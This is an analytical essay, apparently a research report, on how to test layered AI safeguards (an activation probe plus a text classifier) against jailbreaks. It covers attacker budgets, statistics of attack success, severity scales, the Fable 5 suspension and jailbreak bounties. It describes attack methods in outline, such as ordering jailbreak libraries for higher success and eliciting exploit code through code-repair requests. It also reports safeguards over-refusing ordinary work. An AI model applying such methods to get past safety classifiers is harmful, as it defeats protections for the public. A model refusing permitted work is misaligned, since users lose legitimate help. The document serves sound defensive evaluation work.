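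Nobody appears to have published the full test for an activation probe and a text classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards include two probes and a text classifier, but they never attacked a probe and the classifier as a two-layer system. The classifier alone stopped almost everything under their main attack, which left little room to measure what a probe would add. Their target models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, date from 2023. Anthropic had people attack its probe-classifier system live, but only as a whole. Results from its earlier cascade of two text classifiers can't replace the missing tests, because that cascade guarded a different model and had a different first stage.

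Outsiders could run all four versions of the test on an open model, with a probe they train themselves and a public text classifier.

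## How much effort the attacker may spend

The results of the four runs are comparable only if the attacker has the same budget in each. A budget consists of queries, hours, skill, computing power, money and accounts. A test that limits one of these may leave the others unlimited.

### What an attacker spends

An outsider can practise offline against a text classifier but not against a closed model's probe, so the same resource can help an attacker far more against one layer than the other.

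| Resource | Use against the text classifier | Use against the probe of a closed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries to the live system | Confirming attacks prepared elsewhere | Every step of the work |
| Queries to local copies | Almost unlimited private practice | Little, without the model's activations |
| Human hours | Mostly offline practice | Live attempts, and replacing closed accounts |
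| Skill | Building a good substitute | Working out from blocked answers what the probe reacts to |
| Computing power | Running substitutes and automated searches | Little, as live queries are the bottleneck |
| Money | Hardware and hired help | Live queries and new accounts |
| Accounts | A few | Possibly many, as each series of blocked attempts may cost one |

Suppose an attacker sends a million queries to a local text classifier they built themselves, then 50 to the live system. A report that counts only live queries would give the budget as 50. That limit would hardly restrict the attacker's work on the text classifier, but it would leave them little chance to learn about the probe. Testers should count live and local queries separately.

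Practice on local models is easy to leave out when counting an attacker's effort. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a separate attacker model against each defended open model, which would count as zero queries to a live service. Of two prompt-injection defences tested on GPT-OSS-20B, the one that had done better against fixed attacks did worse against the trained attacker, letting through 57% of its attacks compared with 37% for the other.

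Work done before the test is just as easy to miss. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes tests that allowed five attempts per harmful question, using a fixed library of 30 jailbreaks. The simplest strategy tried the jailbreaks in order of their past success rates, which the researchers had measured on 50 other questions. Running each jailbreak once on each of those questions takes 1,500 attempts, none of which count towards the limit of five. Against GPT-5.2 with no added defence, this strategy succeeded on 77% of questions, compared with 19% when the jailbreaks were tried in random order.

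Another strategy in the same study used a language model to rank the jailbreaks for each question, and adjusted the ranking using earlier results. It spent about 12,000 tokens per question ranking the jailbreaks and 2,400 running the attacks. Most of the ranking prompt was the same each time, so the system could reuse earlier processing, but a count of attack tokens alone would still leave out most of the computation.

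Skill is the hardest resource to measure. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, which tests whether models leak secrets or follow planted instructions, three language models attacked the same targets with the same 15-round limit. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 53 of 315 contests, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38 and GPT-5.4 in 17. The researchers did not log the experiment's cost, but they estimate that it took about 26,000 model calls and 110 million tokens.

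### Success as a curve

A single success rate describes one budget, and the rate at another budget can be very different. Jain and colleagues recorded the round in which each attack first succeeded, so their results can be read at several limits:

| Rounds allowed | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
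| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly secure. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to limit computing costs, so the last row doesn't show the maximum rates. Opus did worse than GPT-5.4 with three rounds and better with 15, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The rows for smaller limits come from the same 15-round contests, and an attacker told it had only three rounds might have played differently. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher 15-round rates, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%, but the full paper revises them.

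The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. The attack with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth attempt.

The shape of the curve depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If every question had a 9% chance of yielding on each attempt, nearly all would yield within 100 attempts. If a few yield easily and most almost never do, the average can also be 9%, but the curve rises quickly and then flattens. Feng and colleagues model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ determines how quickly the remaining questions yield. If $S_n$ is the share of questions on which at least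 one of $n$ attempts succeeds, then for a larger number of attempts $N$:

$$1 - S_N \approx (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 60% of questions are unbroken after 100 attempts each. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about 48% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts, but with $\alpha = 0.3$ only about 30% would. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per question to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Their method needs some successful attempts to estimate $\alpha$, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't learn between attempts.

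An attacker can also succeed more often with the same number of attempts by trying jailbreaks in a better order. In the scheduling study, the researchers tested this on GPT-5.2 guarded by the text classifier LlamaGuard. Trying jailbreaks in order of past success worked on 3% of questions with one attempt and 19% with five. A strategy that used a language model's ranking and earlier results worked on 14% and 35%. Both strategies used the same 30 jailbreaks, so the difference came entirely from the order.

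For a system with a probe and a text classifier, testers should plot attack success against the number of live queries and again against total hours, and state how much the attackers practiced locally beforehand. If the two curves differ a lot, the attackers probably did much of their work locally, where the provider couldn't see it.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers make $n$ attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

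$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 0.3%. Medical researchers call this approximation, $3/n$ for $n$ attempts, the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero observed events do not prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thorough the search was. Testers can also choose a confidence level other than 95%, which might matter for pilot data, according to *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. At 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

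At a success rate of 0.3%, 1,000 further attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that the next attacker with the same number of attempts gets through. But the true rate may be far below the bound, and at 0.03% the attacker's chance would be 26%. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

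The bound for a whole test also does not show differences between questions. The rule of three works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age groups in drug trials. If testers spread 1,000 attempts evenly over ten questions and every attempt fails, the bound for each question is about 3%, ten times the overall bound.

### Attackers who learn

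A person or program that learns from failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the attempts are not independent. Jain and colleagues tested how much this learning matters by running the same attackers with and without a memory of earlier rounds. The attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests without memory and in 13 with it.

If each contest without memory ran its full 15 rounds, all 540 attempts failed, and the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at most 8% of the time. The attackers with memory succeeded 36% of the time. The experiment covered only three scenarios, and Opus achieved 11 of the 13 successes, so a weaker attacker may gain little from memory.

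Defences can also use memory. In a separate experiment, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model had access to the earlier rounds. A provider that looks for patterns across conversations might get a similar benefit, although the experiment didn't test this.

One way to keep the statistics valid is to treat each tester's whole campaign as a single observation. If ten testers work separately, make 100 attempts each and all fail, the test has ten independent results, not 1,000. The exact formula then gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a similar tester with the same budget would succeed. (The $3/n$ shortcut is too rough for only ten results.) This bound holds only if the testers don't share ideas, and it doesn't apply to more skilled attackers or longer campaigns.

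### Testers who stop early

Some testers give up before their time runs out. Suppose ten testers have up to 20 hours each. Two succeed after 5 hours, four give up after 10, one succeeds after 15, and three use all 20 without succeeding. The success rate is 30% if the four who gave up are counted as failures and 50% if they are left out.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts each tester only for the hours they worked. At hour 5, two of ten testers succeed, so 80% have not. At hour 15, one of the four testers still working succeeds, which reduces the 80% by a quarter, to 60%. The estimated success rate after 20 hours is therefore 40%.

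The 40% estimate assumes that the people who gave up were as likely to succeed as those who continued. They may have quit because they were stuck, in which case 40% is too high. Testers can show how much this matters by calculating the rate as if none of the four who quit would have succeeded, and again as if all of them would have, which gives a range from 30% to 70%. Jain and colleagues did this for 13 contests that ended early, and their overall success rate moved only from 11.4% to 12.8%.

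The average effort in the scheduling study is misleading because the study counts each failed question as five attempts, the maximum allowed. With LlamaGuard running, the best strategy averaged 3.9 attempts but failed on 65% of the questions. Without the five-attempt limit, the average number of attempts needed to succeed could be much higher.

Testers may also stop trying hard without quitting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards and replacing those who do much worse than the rest. It also advises against using testers who own shares in the developer, because they gain if the model is released.

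### AISI's measurements of expert effort

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and over seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The jailbreaks were similarly successful, getting the earlier model to comply with 98% of the requests and the later one with 89%.

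The two times measure different kinds of work, however. On the earlier model, the expert found and applied a publicly known flaw, and the 10 minutes don't include the time others had spent discovering it. On the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. If the earlier model's developer had fixed the known flaw, attacking that model might have taken much longer, even with no other improvement. Reusing an attack is generally easier than inventing one. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same model, 67% succeeded again.

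The comparison also covers only two unnamed models and a single category of misuse, one of those that developers defend most heavily. On another model, AISI's experts needed five hours to get compliance with biological requests but only 10 minutes for those in another category. AISI cautions that compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the one on the later model.

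Hours of human testing are also a poor measure of what automated attackers can do. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers which had withstood all but one attack in over 3,700 hours of human testing.

### From effort to risk

Seven hours of expert work may deter one attacker but be trivial for another. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need a way to set thresholds for such measurements before they can base release decisions on them. One method, used in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, is to estimate how much time the safeguards add to a harmful project and how many people would give up as a result.

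The method starts with a set of harmful requests that represents what a project would need. Each tester tries to get as many answered as possible, which produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time. Instead of banning a tester's account, the developer tells the tester when it would have been banned and adds time to their total. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates them to get $E(r)$, the time spent evading safeguards to have $r$ requests answered.

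For a system with a probe and a text classifier, $E(r)$ should include both offline practice on the text classifier and live work on the probe. Only the live work would add time lost to bans.

Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a project succeeds after time $t$ with an unguarded model, and let $Q$ be the number of requests a person makes per day. With safeguards, the person reaches the same point later:

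$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

The expected harm per year is then

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of projects people start each year, $D$ is the average damage if one succeeds, and $f_T(t)$ describes how long people are willing to continue. The developer calculates $R_{\text{none}}$ in the same way for a world without the model and subtracts it, which leaves the risk that the guarded model adds. (The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ uses the success curve for an unguarded model, which appears to be a misprint.)

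In this invented example, people start 50 projects a year, and each project has no chance of success until a certain day and a 10% chance from then on. The table shows how many successes to expect depending on when that day comes.

| Situation | Days needed | Share of people who continue that long | Expected successes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 200 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 40% | 2.00 |
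| Guarded model, 90 days of evasion | 120 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Guarded model, 10 days of evasion | 40 | 35% | 1.75 |

If evading the safeguards takes 90 days, the guarded model adds 0.15 successes a year. If a better jailbreak cuts that time to 10 days, it adds 1.65, eleven times as many. The result depends heavily on how long attackers are willing to keep trying, which experts have to estimate because no attack test can measure it.

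Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend and assumes the AI model affects risk only by saving them time. It also treats projects as independent, although one published jailbreak could shorten all of them.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues requires testing to continue after release and gives the developer a month to respond if the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit. In the paper's example simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. Harm that needs only a few answers could happen much faster, and they leave this possibility unresolved.

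## Narrow and universal jailbreaks, and how severity is rated

How much a jailbreak adds to the risk depends partly on its breadth, meaning how many different harmful requests it works for. Suppose an attacker needs 2 hours to find a jailbreak that works for one request, and 40 hours to find a universal one. If a project needs $r$ requests answered, the time spent on evasion is

$$E_{\text{narrow}}(r) = 2r, \qquad E_{\text{universal}}(r) = 40$$

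An attacker whose project needs 300 requests would spend 600 hours on narrow jailbreaks, compared with 40 on a universal one. The universal jailbreak isn't worth the effort for a project with fewer than 20 requests.

Many jailbreak techniques fall between narrow and universal. If a technique works for 90% of the kinds of request a project involves, and the project has ten essential steps, the technique has only about a 35% chance of covering all ten ($0.9^{10}$, if its failures are independent). The attacker has to get any steps it misses some other way, so breadth matters most when causing harm takes many steps.

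A narrow jailbreak can still be severe if a single answer enables most of the harm. Anthropic gives the example of a previously unknown, hard-to-find, critical flaw in widely used software. After the model reveals such a flaw, the attacker doesn't need the jailbreak to work again.

### Breaks that reach only the safety margin

The safety margin consists of the probably harmless requests that a system blocks. Users lose some legitimate answers because of it, but an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary obtains only something that the developer blocked out of caution.

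The table separates four kinds of break. Anthropic uses the last three categories, and the single question is the most limited case.

| Kind of break | What gets through |
| --- | --- |
| Single question | One answer, from a prompt that doesn't work for other questions |
| Minor jailbreak | Content in the safety margin |
| Narrow harmful jailbreak | One specific kind of harmful behaviour |
| Universal jailbreak | A whole class of harmful behaviours |

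Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four tiers. Prohibited use includes ransomware and sabotage of power grids. High-risk dual use covers work that attackers and professional defenders both do, such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and benign use includes debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk tiers. The safety margin covers a large part of the low-risk tier and some benign work.

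A jailbreak's breadth and harmfulness are separate properties. A technique that unblocks everything in the safety margin and nothing else is broad but not very dangerous. A narrow technique can be harmful even if it unblocks only one kind of exploit. Testers should therefore draw target questions from every tier and report a success rate for each.

Counting jailbreaks hides these differences. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The testing stopped early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum. The count doesn't show how many of the 11 produced anything dangerous. One of Anthropic's external testers found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the tester applied 30 public jailbreak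 techniques. Both results could be right if the testers used different jailbreaks or asked for different things.

A wide margin can even raise the count, because it gives attackers more harmless content to unblock.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also released the same model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Participants in a bounty programme had already made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 in an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one, according to the news site SC Media. AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

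Anthropic had also run an automated attacker for up to 400 turns, letting it rewind whenever the system blocked it. The attacker's success rate was 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, though most of the tasks were simple.

Within days of the launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

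The Amazon report is not public, but Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, describes what appears to be the same report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had shown it to her privately. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

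In Anthropic's account, which sounds slightly worse, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

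Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, but the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

The classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made, or whether anyone adapted the technique to the new classifier. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker's overall chance grows with repeated attempts, though Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help.

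### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The government had some reason to worry. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so the public's access to those abilities depends on how well the safeguards work. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

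A demonstration on a few pieces of code also shows only the minimum a technique can do. Officials couldn't tell from it whether the same technique would get the model to find flaws that no other model could.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order gave no details and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the controls. CyberScoop reported that Senator Warner questioned whether the motive was national security, given the administration's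 hostility to Anthropic.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the results in the report added little risk. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the right test would be to use it on harder code and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI's test methods and the analysis behind the directive are not public.

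Anthropic's claim that the break stayed within the safety margin is also debatable. The company's tiers exempt vulnerabilities that other models can find, but they list exploit development as high-risk without any such exemption. The one exploit demonstration might therefore count as a narrow harmful jailbreak, even though Haiku 4.5 could produce it too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, states that all users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, though not in compiled programs. Some of what counted as a bypass in June was therefore permitted by September. A tester comparing the two versions has to apply the same harm policy to both, or a change in policy will look like a change in robustness.

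Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier stopped the reported technique, but the extra false alarms partly support her prediction. After the relaunch, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power. According to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cyber safeguards also interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, causing Fable 5.1 to score 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1.

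### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Shortly after the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

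An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works for | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
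| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes, once the attacker has the technique | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, regardless of how broad or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the useful answers hasn't gained much expertise from the model.

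Adding the scores can give very different jailbreaks the same rating. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes because it finds one devastating flaw, but only a skilled specialist can use it and its finder has kept it secret. Another that scores 1 on every axis also totals 4, so both get the same provisional level.

The assessor can correct for this by raising the final level, for example if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, the developer has no quick fix, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others. The assessor cannot set the final level below the provisional one, so a developer cannot calculate a high score for its own product and then explain it away. But the developer may still have a lot of discretion in scoring the axes, especially capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment.

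The Fable 5 dispute would have been about that axis, capability gain. If the Amazon technique could only do what weaker models already did, its capability gain was zero and it rates CJS-0. If it could also have found flaws that those models could not, the rating might be much higher. Using the scale, both sides would have seen what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed to test the technique on harder code.

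Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show why the comparison matters. In two of its three hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, and the jailbreak is severe. In the third, a present-day model finds it, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model's behaviour is the same in each case, but the baseline has changed. The CJS-0 rating doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because it comes from a new calculation.

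A moving baseline makes sense for measuring added risk, but it means that severity ratings can change even when a model's safeguards don't. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks on the well-guarded model are rated less severe. Test reports therefore need to date each severity rating and name the tools used as the baseline.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes four days before Anthropic first outlined its own. Three roughly match Anthropic's: universality, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or throughout a long task the model carries out on its own. Depth would affect a CJS rating only indirectly, for example through capability gain, which seems a gap because a real cyberattack can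 take many steps. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce and rate each jailbreak, so that the result would not depend on the developer's judgement.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with CVSS, the standard system for rating ordinary software flaws. Anyone with a copy of the affected software can usually check a CVSS rating, but a jailbreak rating is harder to check because the developer can retrain the classifiers overnight and outsiders can't keep a copy of the old version.

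### Whether the scale suits biology

Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity, and it would need changes for biology. The biggest problem is the score for capability gain, which is higher if a jailbreak helps experts and not only novices. The Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) defines two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 means it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A jailbreak that gave novices CB-1 help could score low on capability gain, even though such help is one of the main harms the safeguards are meant to prevent.

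Breadth is also hard to measure. The scale counts distinct targets and attack types, but a jailbreak that got a system to answer every question about making one pathogen would be extremely dangerous while covering only one target. For biology, a better measure would be the share of a project's essential steps that the jailbreak covers.

The baseline is also harder to establish for weapon recipes. Anthropic could give the same code to several models and see whether each found the flaw, but nobody can safely test a weapon recipe that way. Assessors would have to rely on expert opinion or the kind of rubric grading described earlier. Software owners can patch Log4Shell, but a published recipe may have no equivalent fix. The recipe remains dangerous even if a model that repeats it adds little risk.

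The safety margin also applies to biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, so a jailbreak then might have unlocked only help with interpreting a blood test. Since the August update, Fable 5 has answered most such questions without a jailbreak, but Anthropic still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. A biology jailbreak found since the update is therefore more likely to have unlocked potentially dangerous help.

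### Severity and the layer that failed

None of the four axes records which layer failed. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards use a probe and a text classifier in the same two stages as the production system of January 2026. A jailbreak that keeps the probe from escalating would receive the same rating as one that gets past the combined decision, if both gave attackers the same abilities. The layer could affect the rating only if the developer could not fix the failure soon and the assessor used their discretion to account for that.

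In its account of the June episode, Anthropic also doesn't say which detector missed the technique, and describes its fix only as an improved safety classifier. Testers should therefore publish what each layer did alongside any severity rating.

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it. Anthropic replied that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which does not switch off the classifiers. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company also said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless describes the restriction on cyberattacks as "bypassed within days". Anthropic uses the word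 "jailbreak" more narrowly, only for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

Fable passes flagged requests to an older model instead of refusing them, so an attacker can get a harmful answer from the older model and think that Fable wrote it. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model. Such a break may still be harmful, but it doesn't give the attacker Fable's abilities. Testers should therefore record which model wrote each answer and compare the answer's level of detail with what that model and unguarded Fable would each produce.

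### Claims of a universal jailbreak

Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but AISI may have come close. CNAS, citing the system card, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, though it does use the word for one that AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

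In July 2026, someone publicly claimed to have found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but neither Anthropic nor a government institute appears to have confirmed it. To confirm this, an independent tester would have to run the technique on a range of high-risk and prohibited requests that its finder had not chosen, and check that Fable itself wrote the answers.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This statement is narrower than the one in June. A universal jailbreak that took experts months of work, and that its finders kept secret, would score low for discoverability and perhaps for ease of weaponization, so it could be rated below critical.

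## Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks of their models. These bounty programmes are also tests, because many people attack the same system under fixed rules and the developer counts what they find. The meaning of the count depends on who can take part, what they can query, which questions they must get answered, how good the answers must be, how much a success pays, and what testers may say about it.

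### Who takes part and what they attack

Both companies choose their testers. About 800 people applied to Anthropic's first programme, announced in the summer of 2024. Sharma and colleagues had a language model grade the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried jailbreaking before. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. OpenAI invites people from a vetted list of biology testers and also reviews applications, which in September 2025 had to include a track record and a 150-word plan. Vetting keeps some dangerous people out, but the remaining testers are not a representative sample of attackers.

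Accepted testers have roughly the outsider level of access described earlier. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they get a free model alias, a separate name for calling the model. The alias runs Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers. The target changes whenever Anthropic updates either of them, so each result needs a date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, so its outcome might not hold for the same model in ChatGPT.

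### Questions and pass marks

Anthropic shares a set of harmful biology questions with accepted testers, who must keep the questions secret. Testers can then check their progress, but they can also tune a technique until it works on those questions and few others. A developer could check for this by trying each winning technique on questions the testers haven't seen.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asks for a single prompt that gets every question answered from a new conversation "without prompting moderation". The last condition makes the bounty a test of the model and its detectors together. The first version, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), came out two months earlier and did not include that condition.

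In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its occasional bounties into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. The table compares the terms.

| | Anthropic, ongoing | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, April 2026 | OpenAI, from July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Latest model with its live classifiers | ChatGPT agent, then GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 |
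| Questions | A shared set on biology | Ten on biology and chemistry | Five on biology | A fixed biology challenge |
| Top reward | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $25,000 for the first | $25,000 for the first | $50,000 |
| Partial success | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
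| Non-disclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The challenge is harder when it has more questions. If a technique works on 80% of the questions in a domain and its failures are independent, it has an 11% chance of working on all of ten randomly chosen questions and a 33% chance of working on all of five. If the questions were equally difficult, OpenAI's change from ten to five would triple this technique's chance of winning, even with no change in the safeguards.

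### Payment and secrecy

Paying only the first tester to find a universal jailbreak encourages testers to hurry and gives anyone who finds another one later little reason to report it. Anthropic pays for every universal jailbreak that is new to it, but it has discretion over what qualifies, so testers can't be sure that a technique will earn anything.

Universal jailbreaks also pay less than the most serious conventional security flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top reward in its separate security bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. Skilled testers can also enter contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading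 companies.

Under Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement, testers may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, any details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Keeping a technique secret makes sense if it could help someone build a weapon, but outsiders then have to rely on the developer's own summary. Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI, whose four announcements don't include the number of attempts, hours or successes, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate from them.

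### Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025

Participants in Anthropic's first programme found no universal jailbreak in two months, but the prototype they tested refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which few customers would have accepted. Anthropic then ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons.

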